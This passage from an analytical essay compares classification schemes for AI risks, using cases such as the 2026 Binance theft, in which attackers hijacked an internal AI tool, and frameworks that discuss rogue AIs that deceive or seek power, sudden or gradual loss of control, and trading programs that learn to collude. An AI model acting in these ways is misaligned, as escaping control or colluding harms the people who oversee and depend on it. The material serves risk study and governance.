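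Letting the existential group overlap with the others requires the least change. An organisation that already uses the five groups could keep its headings and add a rule that any threat labelled existential also stays in every other group that applies. The most severe outcomes would stay visible in one place, including those that start with terrorists or dictators. But some threats would be counted more than once, and two offices might each assume that the other was in charge. The rule would also need a clear threshold for "existential", or people who wanted more money for their own subject would have a reason to use the label.

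The second axis is worth the extra work for a government that has to compare many threats, as long as the designers widen the technological group to include loss of control. The renamed group would work better for a laboratory that mainly studies AI behaviour. Deliberate overlap suits a short workshop, where people need to remember the worst outcomes but have no time to grade every threat.

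## What happens when one threat belongs to several groups?

The existential group overlaps with the others because it describes severity. The other four overlap with each other because a threat usually has a source, a method, an immediate target and eventual victims, and each of these can suggest a different group. Anyone who assigns a threat to only one group has to choose which of these features to classify it by, and the five-group scheme has no stated principle for choosing.

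### Four questions about the same threat

Here are the scheme's four usual examples, with the group that each answer most naturally suggests.

| Threat (usual group) | Who acts? | By what means? | What is hit first? | Who finally suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberterrorism (geopolitical) | Militants: geopolitical | Hacking tools: technological | A computer network: technological | A government under pressure: geopolitical |
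| Financial manipulation (economic) | A dishonest trader: economic | Machine-written rumours: technological | Other traders' beliefs: social | Investors: economic |
| Infrastructure fragility (technological) | Firms that all choose one supplier: economic | Shared software: technological | A water network: technological | Households without water: no group fits well |
| Deepfake-driven distrust (social) | A foreign state or a local campaign: geopolitical or social | AI-made video: technological | Viewers' beliefs: social | Voters: social |

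No single question produces all four usual placements. Asking about means doesn't help, because the answer is always "technological". Asking who finally suffers comes closest, with three out of four, but it leaves infrastructure fragility without a group because the scheme has no heading for harm to people's health. People produce the usual list by switching questions, classifying cyberterrorism by its eventual victim and infrastructure fragility by what breaks.

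The switch is easy to miss when the examples are familiar. Suppose instead that criminals use cloned voices to persuade thousands of a bank's customers to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. One analyst calls this a social risk because the criminals deceived the public, and cites deepfakes as a precedent. Another calls it economic because of the bank's failure, and cites cyberterrorism. Since both have a precedent, they can't use the scheme to settle the disagreement.

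### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange for cryptocurrencies (digital money that people can send without a bank). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of how they did it.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its currency, downloaded a developer tool he had found through a search engine. The tool contained malware. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his login details, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fake company interviewed him several times, including on a video call with the supposed chief executive.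 The engineer then downloaded a coding test that infected his computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen login details to run a script against the service that authorises payments from the wallets. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that almost $400 million left in the first transactions. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed after the company began investigating. Binance lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the hackers' access during the attack.

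The theft is geopolitical if threats are classified by who carried them out. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI's alert named North Korea as responsible. US agencies have repeatedly warned that such thefts help pay for the country's weapons. North Korea denies any role, and its spokesperson Kim Yo Jong called the accusation "absurd". If a private gang turned out to be responsible, the theft would be an ordinary crime and would no longer belong in the geopolitical group.

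Even if the FBI is right, other people may have joined in later. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, as saying that the group the FBI blames usually hands stolen funds quickly to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The question "Who acts?" could then have different answers for the theft and the laundering.

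The case is economic when classified by who lost money. Binance replaced 98 percent of the affected assets from its own funds, according to AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026), so the company, not its customers, bore most of the loss. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026), though the two sums may overlap. Even if Binance recovers everything frozen or intercepted by 3 November, about $3.5 billion will still be missing.

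The economic label fits less well if the group covers only threats that can damage whole markets. One very rich company suffered a record loss, but the wider market held up. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, credited US law enforcement with keeping the price of bitcoin from dropping significantly.

The case is technological if it is classified by how the hackers got in. They broke into computers, hijacked an AI tool and misused a payment service, and Binance has since rebuilt or replaced the systems they affected. All three labels are correct, so choosing one depends on the purpose of the classification.

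### How much AI mattered

Whoever classifies the theft first has to decide whether it belongs on a list of AI risks, because experts disagree about how much AI contributed.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused login details, and says, "None of it required a model". Cybore makes a system for detecting suspicious activity during video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But Binance's account supports his main point, since it mentions an AI tool at only one stage of the attack itself.

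*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report in which security experts suggest that North Korean hackers may be using AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. The experts point to how complex and precise recent attacks have been, but nobody has confirmed that the hackers used AI in this way.

The speed of the theft also raised suspicions. Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, reports that the hackers took the money in as little as 20 minutes. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, said the transactions were too fast and too large for a person to have approved them. That shows the hackers used automation, but an ordinary script can send payments quickly without AI. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, thought the laundering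 was probably automated under human supervision rather than done by an AI agent.

Early estimates also understated the preparation time. TRM Labs, another tracing company, put the start of preparations only 36 hours before the theft, but Binance later traced the campaign back to June. With five months to carry out the deception, the hackers would have needed less help from AI than if they had prepared in a day and a half.

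Sabin also quotes Vijay Balasubramaniyan of Pindrop Security, who says that North Koreans sent 1 in 47 of the job applications his customers received in 2026, up from 1 in 343 the year before. He attributes much of the increase to AI. This is good evidence that fake identities have become easier to create, but these North Koreans were applying for jobs, whereas the Binance attackers pretended to offer one.

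The same group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so it was already capable of very large thefts. A researcher should probably leave Binance out if the list covers only incidents that could not have happened without AI, but should include it, because of the hijacked tool, if the list covers any incident in which an AI system played a part. This choice affects how many incidents there are to classify.

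### Overlap and cascade

An overlap is a single event that fits two groups, while a cascade occurs when harm in one group causes harm in another. They are easy to confuse because both give an incident more than one label.

The fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which was probably AI-generated, illustrates the difference. It showed black smoke beside a building and spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023, helped by an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes. Local officials confirmed that there had been no explosion.

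The fake Pentagon picture started a cascade from the social group to the economic group. People believed the explosion was real, and then some of them, or their trading programs, sold shares. An exchange could have kept prices from moving by pausing trading, even while everyone still believed the picture. The Binance theft was an overlap because the theft and the company's loss were the same event, so nobody could have prevented the loss without preventing the theft.

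The theft may also start its own cascade if North Korea spends the proceeds on missiles. The thieves first have to disguise where the money came from and exchange it for a currency they can spend. Investigators can intervene at each stage, so the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges to block them. Investigators have to act quickly, though. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

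Records should list an overlap as one entry with several labels, and a cascade as two entries with a note of which caused the other. If a clerk recorded the Pentagon case as a single incident labelled "social, economic", a later reader could not tell whether a fake picture had moved the market or a falling market had prompted somebody to make the picture, and so whether the remedy was faster corrections or calming investors.

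The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) treats a risk's category separately from its effects. The Forum asked survey respondents about the consequences of each risk in a separate set of questions and used the answers to draw a network of causes and effects. Respondents saw societal polarization and economic downturn as the most connected risks. The report also describes a possible cascade in which false information undermines newly elected governments and leads to unrest, from violent protests to terrorism. These links are expert opinion, but because the Forum records them separately, each risk can stay in one category however far its effects spread.

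### The Forum's changing categories

Choosing that one category has still been difficult. The World Economic Forum added misinformation and disinformation to its list in 2023 and classed it as a societal risk. The definition emphasised its effect on the public, who come to distrust facts and authority. By 2026 the Forum classed it as technological, possibly because AI-made content had grown. In the survey for the 2024 report, 53 percent of respondents chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" as one of up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis that year. That wording emphasises how the content is made.

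Infrastructure moved out of the technological category over the same period. The 2023 list had a technological risk called "Breakdown of critical information infrastructure", which covered the internet, public utilities and satellites. It also had a societal risk that covered inadequate transport, housing and health care. In the 2026 list, disruptions to critical infrastructure are an economic risk.

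Each of these placements is reasonable, but the two made in 2026 are hard to justify by the same principle. If the Forum sorted risks by what they hit first, misinformation would be societal and infrastructure technological, as they were in 2023. If it sorted them by the means that cause the harm, misinformation could be technological, but so could an infrastructure failure caused by faulty software. The 2026 list makes sense only if misinformation is sorted by means and infrastructure by cost.

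These moves affect comparisons between years. In its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum noted a rise in concern about technological risks, and said misinformation came fifth, with 7 percent of respondents choosing it as the top risk for the year. Under the 2023 categories, those answers would have counted as concern about societal risks. Comparing individual risks is a safer way to follow opinion over time than comparing whole categories.

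Cyberattacks had a different problem, because the 2023 list mentioned them in several places at once.

| Entry in the 2023 list | Category | How cyberattacks come in |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate conflict | Geopolitical | As one form that a conflict can take |
| Use of weapons of mass destruction | Geopolitical | As a type of weapon |
| Breakdown of critical information infrastructure | Technological | As a possible cause |
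| Widespread cybercrime and cyber insecurity | Technological | As the risk itself, including fraud and theft |

The Binance theft would probably go in the last row, although the FBI's account involves a state. The entry's later name changes would have made the choice harder. It became "Cyber insecurity" in the 2024 report and "Cyber espionage and warfare" in 2025. The World Economic Forum changed it back to "Cyber insecurity" for 2026 to make the risk clearer to respondents. A government that steals cryptocurrency for money is not obviously engaged in espionage or warfare, so a respondent in 2025 might have wondered where to put such a theft.

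The 2023 list similarly spread AI across several groups, and no risk had "AI" in its name. AI appeared in the technological group among the adverse outcomes of new technologies. A geopolitical risk included autonomous weapons, and a societal risk included job losses from automation.

### Counting 100 incidents

Overlap matters most when people count incidents. A researcher can assign each incident to exactly one group (single coding) or to every group that applies (multiple coding). Suppose there are 100 incidents of five kinds, none severe enough to be existential.

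| Kind of incident | Number | Group by what is hit first | Group by who finally suffers | Every group that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of office software that many firms share | 25 | Technological | Economic | Technological, economic |
| Theft from a company by a state's hackers | 20 | Technological | Economic | Geopolitical, economic, technological |
| Fake news that moves a share price | 15 | Social | Economic | Social, economic |
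| Deepfake of a politician | 25 | Social | Social | Social |
| Militants' attack on a government network | 15 | Technological | Geopolitical | Geopolitical, technological |

Adding up the incidents in each group gives three very different results.

| Group | Single coding, by what is hit first | Single coding, by who finally suffers | Multiple coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical | 0 | 15 | 35 |
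| Economic | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Technological | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Social | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 195 |

With single coding, the technological share falls from 60 percent to zero when the researcher asks a different question about the same incidents. Both figures are accurate, so the percentages mean little unless readers also know the coding rule.

Multiple coding avoids this choice and keeps information that single coding loses. In the example, all 35 geopolitical incidents are also technological, which neither single-coded column could show. This overlap suggests that a defence ministry should hire network engineers.

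The drawback is that the groups add up to 195 percent of the incidents, because one incident can have several labels. Technological incidents are 60 percent of all incidents, but technological labels are only 31 percent of all labels (60 ÷ 195). A pie chart of the labels would show 31 percent, and many readers would mistake that for the share of incidents. Financial losses can also be counted more than once. If three offices each reported the $6.3 billion Binance theft under their own heading and a minister added up their reports, the loss would appear to be $18.9 billion.

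Some researchers might prefer to split each incident equally among its groups, so that a theft with three labels adds a third to each. The totals then come to 100 again, apart from rounding: about 14 geopolitical, 27 economic, 27 technological and 33 social. But the social group is now the largest, mainly because a deepfake of a politician has only one label and keeps its full weight. It is also unclear what it would mean for a third of the Binance theft to be geopolitical.

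Assigning a threat to several groups also requires restraint. Almost any large theft will reduce someone's trust in something, and a coder who adds "social" for that reason will soon be adding it to nearly every case. One remedy is to require documented harm of each kind, such as a measured loss or a service that stopped. For Binance, this would support the economic and technological labels, while the geopolitical label would depend on how convincing the FBI's evidence was.

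### When overlap is harmless

Overlap between the five groups does no harm in a workshop that uses them only to prompt discussion, and it may even help. If one table discusses economic risks, another discusses geopolitical risks, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of thinking of state-backed theft, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 84 percent (1 − 0.4²). If the groups were exclusive, only one table would look for this threat, and the chance would be 60 percent.

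Different experts may also notice different things about the same threat. Bankers might ask whether an exchange has enough reserves to repay its customers, while diplomats might ask where the money goes next. A rule that sent the threat only to bankers or only to diplomats would leave out the other's questions.

This defence works as long as nobody uses the headings for anything else. But people tend to keep using workshop notes afterwards. An assistant may copy the headings into a risk register, where each one has a budget and a person in charge, and someone may later turn the register into a chart. Duplicate threats then inflate the totals and can distort rankings and combined probabilities. The organisers can avoid most of this by merging duplicates before counting and recording which question decided each placement.

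Putting one threat in several groups does not work when money or legal rights depend on the label. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya damaged tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The US government blamed the Russian military. Several insurers refused to pay because Merck's policies excluded losses from hostile or warlike action. Merck argued that the exclusion was meant for armed conflict, and in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court agreed. The attack could plausibly be classed as geopolitical, economic and technological, but choosing all three would not have settled the case, because the court had to decide whether the insurers owed Merck the money.

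## How do other taxonomies divide the same threats?

Most other taxonomies sort threats by a set criterion, usually what causes a threat or what it damages, whereas the five-group scheme doesn't specify one. Each taxonomy groups cyberterrorism, financial manipulation, infrastructure fragility, distrust caused by deepfakes and loss of control with different threats.

### Four sources of catastrophe

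Two well-known schemes from 2023 sorted threats by cause. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) named four sources of catastrophe.

| Source | Kind of cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Bioterrorism, propaganda, mass surveillance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, mass unemployment |
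| Organizational risks | Accidental | A leaked model, a weak safety culture |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI system that deceives people or seeks power |

This scheme separates attackers whom the geopolitical group keeps together. Militants who use AI to attack a power grid belong under malicious use, while an army that automates its cyberweapons for fear of falling behind rivals belongs under the AI race.

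The AI race category also covers both states and companies. A firm that skips safety tests to beat a competitor falls under the same heading as a government that does so to beat a rival, whereas the five-group scheme would call the first economic and the second geopolitical. Grouping them makes sense if the remedies are similar, and in both cases no firm or government wants to slow down alone.

Deepfake propaganda falls under malicious use. Infrastructure fragility is closest to organizational risks, which the paper illustrates with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. However, those accidents began inside particular organizations, while a supplier's customers may all fail together even if each had an excellent safety culture. Financial manipulation has no category of its own, and most cases would be too small for a list of catastrophes.

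Loss of control clearly belongs under rogue AIs only if the system escapes by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, and cases where competitors hand over control to AI under the AI race. Model theft is also ambiguous, because it is an organizational failure until the thief uses the model and malicious use after that.

### A decision tree about accountability

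In *TASRA*, also from 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify risks with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who use such questions to list every way a machine could fail.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
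| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
| Were they acting for a government? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

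The tree is exhaustive because every harm falls into one of its categories. Critch and Russell point out that exhaustiveness alone is worth little, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive but useless.

Trading programs that learn to collude fall under Type 1 at the first question in the decision tree if different firms built them. Critch and Russell's example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about $1 trillion off US shares in minutes.

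Infrastructure fragility falls under several types. If ten vendors' products fail because of how they interact, nobody in particular is accountable, and the failure is Type 1. If a volunteer's small AI library fails after spreading unnoticed into thousands of water networks, the failure is Type 2. If a large supplier knows how many people depend on its model but wrongly expects the model to be safe, the failure is Type 3. These distinctions are useful because the volunteer needs to find out who uses the library, while the supplier needs better tests.

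If a company sells a video generator knowing that customers will use it to flood an election with fake videos, the harm belongs in Type 4. The five-group scheme would put it in the social group whether the company had foreseen it or not.

Loss of control has no type of its own. If a company builds a very capable system that it believes is safe, and the system escapes, that is Type 3, the same as the supplier's outage. A gradual loss of control is more likely to be Type 1. In one of the paper's stories, every firm makes ordinary business decisions. Companies automate their management and then nearly all their jobs, because slower competitors fail. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing come to trade mainly with each other. By the time people see that these firms are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down easily.

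The tree is weakest on cyberterrorism, because its questions concern an AI system's creators and not its users. Suppose militants use a commercial model to attack a network. The model's developer is a unified group that expected a major impact, knew of a substantial risk and intended no harm. Following the questions literally puts this case under "willful indifference", which may be unfair to a developer with strong safeguards and doesn't account for the militants. Critch and Russell put terrorism in Type 5, where they also discuss people who repurpose someone else's software, such as a program for delivery drones. They may count anyone who modifies a system as one of its creators, but that would still leave out an attacker who only types requests into an unmodified model.

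### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks more simply, by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England.

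| Threat | Most natural category | Other possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberterrorism | Malicious use | None |
| Financial manipulation | Malicious use, if a person spreads a false rumour | Malfunction or systemic, if programs learn to collude |
| Infrastructure fragility | Malfunction, if one system fails | Systemic, if many operators depend on it |
| Deepfake-driven distrust | Malicious use | Systemic, if trust declines generally |
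| Loss of control | Malfunction | Malicious use or systemic |

Cyberterrorism is easy to classify because the category covers every deliberate attacker, whether a militant, a criminal or a government. An investigator can use the category before knowing the motive. However, it puts a voice-cloning fraud under the same heading as an attack on a state, although very different officials would deal with them.

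The liar's dividend is harder to classify by cause. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake is acting dishonestly but has not used AI, and no AI system has malfunctioned. Systemic risk is the best remaining category, because the excuse works only if convincing fakes are widespread. Bengio and colleagues discuss the erosion of public trust in their section on manipulation, under malicious use, even though they describe it as a system-level harm.

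The report also acknowledges that loss of control fits more than one of its categories. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. But someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, and people could lose control passively by relying on AI for too many decisions. The report partly covers this passive form under risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic.

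In its analysis, active loss of control requires three conditions: the AI must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. An operator may be unable to change the first two but can still limit the third, for example by refusing the system permission to run code or move money.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the first, published in January 2025, because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability. The first edition had a section on single points of failure, the closest match to infrastructure fragility. The 2026 edition drops that section and covers systemic risks in only two, one on jobs and one on human autonomy. The omission does not mean that shared infrastructure has stopped mattering.

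The meaning of "systemic" also varies. In finance, it usually describes the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. In the EU's AI Act, it covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the mechanism. A terrorist attack made possible by such a model could therefore count as a systemic risk under the Act and as malicious use in the International AI Safety Report. *The AI risk repository* calls the wider problem the "jingle jangle fallacies", a term from psychology for giving different things the same name or the same thing different names.

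### The MIT repository: cause and subject together

The MIT team tried to make earlier frameworks comparable by classifying each of their risks twice. The causal taxonomy sorts risks by entity, intent and timing, and the domain taxonomy sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team's database has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The researchers built each taxonomy by starting with an existing one, trying to fit their collected risks into it, and revising it until the risks fit. For the domains, they began with a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The list's six areas roughly match the first six domains, and the seventh domain, which includes loss of control, is new.

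| Domain | Subdomains | How the five test threats fit |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | None |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Infrastructure fragility, if attackers exploit a flaw in an AI system |
| Misinformation | 2 | Deepfake distrust, as the loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Cyberterrorism, market rumours and deepfake campaigns |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Loss of control, if people hand over their decisions |
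| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | None directly, but it covers AI races and job losses |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Loss of control, if AI pursues its own goals; learned collusion; unreliable software |

The domains separate a deepfake campaign from the distrust it causes, while the social group combines the two. They also split financial manipulation, placing false rumours under fraud and manipulation and learned collusion under "multi-agent risks", a subdomain for harm that arises when AI systems interact. Discrimination, privacy and environmental damage each have a clear place as well.

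They are less helpful with infrastructure, which has no subdomain of its own. A failed water network could come under unreliable software, security flaws or multi-agent risks, depending on why it failed. Cyberattacks share a subdomain with weapons and mass harm, so the domain code does not distinguish an attack by a militant from one by a foreign army.

Each risk gets exactly one value for entity, intent and timing, but can belong to several domains. Some of this overlap comes from the headings. The repository describes the domains as a classification by effects, yet "malicious actors" refers to who causes the harm. A subdomain for dangerous capabilities also includes hacking and weapons development, which already appear under malicious actors.

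Combining the two classifications solves some of these problems. A researcher can separate cyberattacks that people carry out with AI from break-ins that an AI system starts without being asked. The five-group scheme would need an extra column to do this.

The causal codes can still be hard to assign. The MIT team calls an outcome intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Programs that learned to collude were pursuing profit, but the collusion was probably unintentional when they learned it. If their owners then noticed and left them running, it became an intentional human decision. The timing is also uncertain, because a fund may train its program in a simulated market before deployment and cause the harm afterwards. About a fifth of the coded risks have "other" as their entity.

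In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Repository website reverses the two numbers, so anyone who copies a code should also copy its name.

The repository has no domain for existential risks and does not record likelihood or severity. This avoids mixing the type of risk with its severity, but readers who want to find the worst risks need another source.

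### Thirteen risks from a literature review

A taxonomy can also start from what researchers already discuss. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published in November 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers screened all the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check closely. The final review used 86.

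From these they drew 13 systemic risks, using the EU's broad meaning of "systemic": control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They separately listed 50 sources that contribute to the risks, including several things that the five-group scheme treats as threats or parts of threats.

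| Threat | Relevant sources | Closest risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberterrorism | Terrorist access | Security |
| Financial manipulation | Trading capabilities | Economy |
| Infrastructure fragility | Algorithmic monoculture, dependency on providers | No clear match |
| Deepfake-driven distrust | Difficulty in detecting synthetic content | Democracy or information |
| Loss of control | Misaligned objectives, limited human oversight | Control |

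Separating sources from risks improves on the five groups. Algorithmic monoculture, in which one AI model dominates, can lead to a blackout, a market crash or the same unfair decision at every bank. In the five-group scheme, an analyst would have to enter monoculture three times or choose one of its effects. When sources are listed separately, it needs only one entry. But the paper does not link specific sources to specific risks, so users have to do that themselves.

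The review also separates "democracy", which includes public trust in institutions, from "information", which covers how people communicate and form beliefs. Distrust caused by deepfakes involves both. "Security" includes cyberwarfare, arms races and geopolitical instability, while "warfare" includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so a nuclear arms race could go in either.

"Irreversible change" has the same flaw as the existential group, since a permanent loss of democracy would belong both there and under "democracy".

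Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of the risks were plausible. They based this first version on a rapid reading of the papers, with a more thorough one to follow, and excluded work not written in English. Their list is therefore good evidence of what English-speaking academics had written about by 2024, but much weaker evidence of what is dangerous.

### Sorting by political effect

*Taxonomy to Regulation*, by Sinan Arda, focuses more narrowly on how AI could harm domestic and international politics, especially in liberal democracies. Its four categories each contain three risks.

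| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Geopolitical pressures | AI arms race; autonomous weapons; a "technopolar" world |
| Malicious usage | Misinformation and disinformation; defamation; cyberattacks |
| Environmental, social and ethical risks | Environmental damage; pressure on jobs; bias and lack of accountability |
| Privacy and trust violations | Surveillance; censorship; erosion of trust |

In a technopolar world, large technology companies become powers in their own right and states lose some of their influence. The five-group scheme could classify this as an economic risk because it involves market concentration, but that would leave out the loss of state influence that worries a foreign ministry.

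Arda moves cyberattacks from the geopolitical category to malicious usage. It also puts deepfakes there, but puts the distrust they cause under privacy and trust. Financial manipulation has no obvious place, because the economic entry is about jobs. Neither does infrastructure fragility, except when someone attacks the infrastructure. Loss of control is mostly absent, although Arda discusses the danger that armed forces will hand decisions to AI in a war too fast for people to follow.

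The 12 risks are "non-mutually exclusive", and Arda concedes that the geopolitical category could fit within a broad definition of malicious use. Slovakia's election in September 2023 shows how easily the categories can overlap. In a fake audio recording released two days before the vote, the leader of a pro-NATO party seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers soon identified it as false, but a 48-hour ban on campaigning hindered the correction. The winning party had promised to stop military aid to Ukraine. Nobody knows whether the recording changed the result, but if it did, disinformation had geopolitical consequences within days.

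### A current scheme with an existential group

The closest recent alternative to the five-group scheme is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It sorts non-military risks by impact, also into five groups: misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; and catastrophic and existential risks.

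Infrastructure fragility fits better here than in most of the other schemes, because the critical systems group covers failures in health care, finance, transport, energy and government. That group includes the danger that many banks depend on a few AI suppliers, which the five-group scheme might call technological or economic. Cyberterrorism goes with fraud under misuse and crime, deepfake distrust goes under information integrity, and loss of control goes in the existential group.

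The World Internet Conference's scheme has two familiar weaknesses. It lists "misuse and crime", which is a cause, among impacts, and its existential group again describes severity rather than a type of impact. The Conference acknowledges that the five groups are not independent and tells users to classify an incident by its primary impact when several apply.

It also compares threats by urgency and by potential consequences. Fast-spreading but local harm, such as fraud, needs a quick response, while slow but widespread harm, such as a loss of skills, needs long-term monitoring. Harm that is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse needs tests and safeguards before deployment. Anything else needs routine management. Two threats in the same group can therefore need different treatment. It sets no numerical thresholds, so officials could disagree about what is urgent.

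### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Instead of choosing one principle, an analyst can record several. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven.

| Dimension | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Intentional; unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Competent; incompetent |
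| Entity | Who acts? | Humans; AI; both |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several interact? | Single-agent; multi-agent |
| Linearity | Does harm follow in a simple sequence, or through feedback? | Linear; non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved? | Internalized; externalized |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a result of an earlier effect? | First-order; second-order |

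These answers allow 192 combinations (2⁶ × 3). Chin applies them to six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. When a dimension does not matter for a particular risk, Chin marks it as "variable".

The five-group scheme has one label for loss of control, but Chin divides it into sudden and gradual risks, much like Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative paths. Chin codes the sudden form as single-agent and linear, and the gradual form as multi-agent and non-linear.

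The definition of geopolitical risk differs even more. The five-group scheme includes cyberterrorism, a direct use of AI, under this heading. Chin treats cyber offence separately and uses "geopolitical" only for an indirect risk, in which countries race to develop AI, the race raises tension, and an unrelated incident then starts a war. Most of the remedies for this risk are therefore diplomatic.

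Chin also traces each risk from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. With cyber offence, the hazard is a model that can hack, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damaged infrastructure or a conflict between states. A developer can intervene early by restricting the model's abilities, a network's owner can strengthen its defences, and a government can prepare to limit the damage.

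For sudden loss of control, Chin puts the main measures before anyone builds a superintelligent system, since there may be no chance to act afterwards. Gradual loss of control begins with useful AI that most people want, which then spreads, replaces workers and leaves people unable to support themselves. Few would agree to give up this AI at the start, so the measures have to come later, such as making sure that people without jobs can still meet their needs.

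Chin's six risks do not include financial manipulation, infrastructure fragility or distrust caused by deepfakes, although Chin does not claim the list is complete. None of the six is coded as "incompetent", so an ordinary software failure has no close match. Chin does use the flash crash as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control, because firms had adopted automated trading over many years before the market fell in minutes. Critch and Russell used the same crash to illustrate unclear responsibility, and it would belong in the economic group of the five-group scheme.

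Some of the codes are debatable. Chin marks cyber offence as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mainly with those directly involved, but an attack on a power company also harms its customers. Chin also codes gradual loss of control inconsistently, giving its competency and order as "variable" in the text but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Coding a threat on seven dimensions records more information than a single label, but coders can disagree on each dimension.

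### What governments and companies use now

The schemes from 2023 and 2024 still influence researchers, but official frameworks mostly use their own categories. According to the World Internet Conference, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026, distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks. A flaw in a model would be an endogenous risk, an attack that uses the model would be an application risk, and the public distrust that followed could be a derivative risk.

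The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk and sets stricter duties for higher levels. For the most capable general-purpose models, a code of practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises the work of managing threats into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, but does not divide the threats themselves into groups.

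AI companies mostly sort threats by what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI, for example, adds safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology.

This approach suits threats that a developer can test for before releasing a model. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had reached consensus on three categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The approach therefore covers cyberterrorism and loss of control well but infrastructure fragility poorly, since no test of a single model can reveal how many water companies will come to depend on it.

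### Choosing a principle for the job

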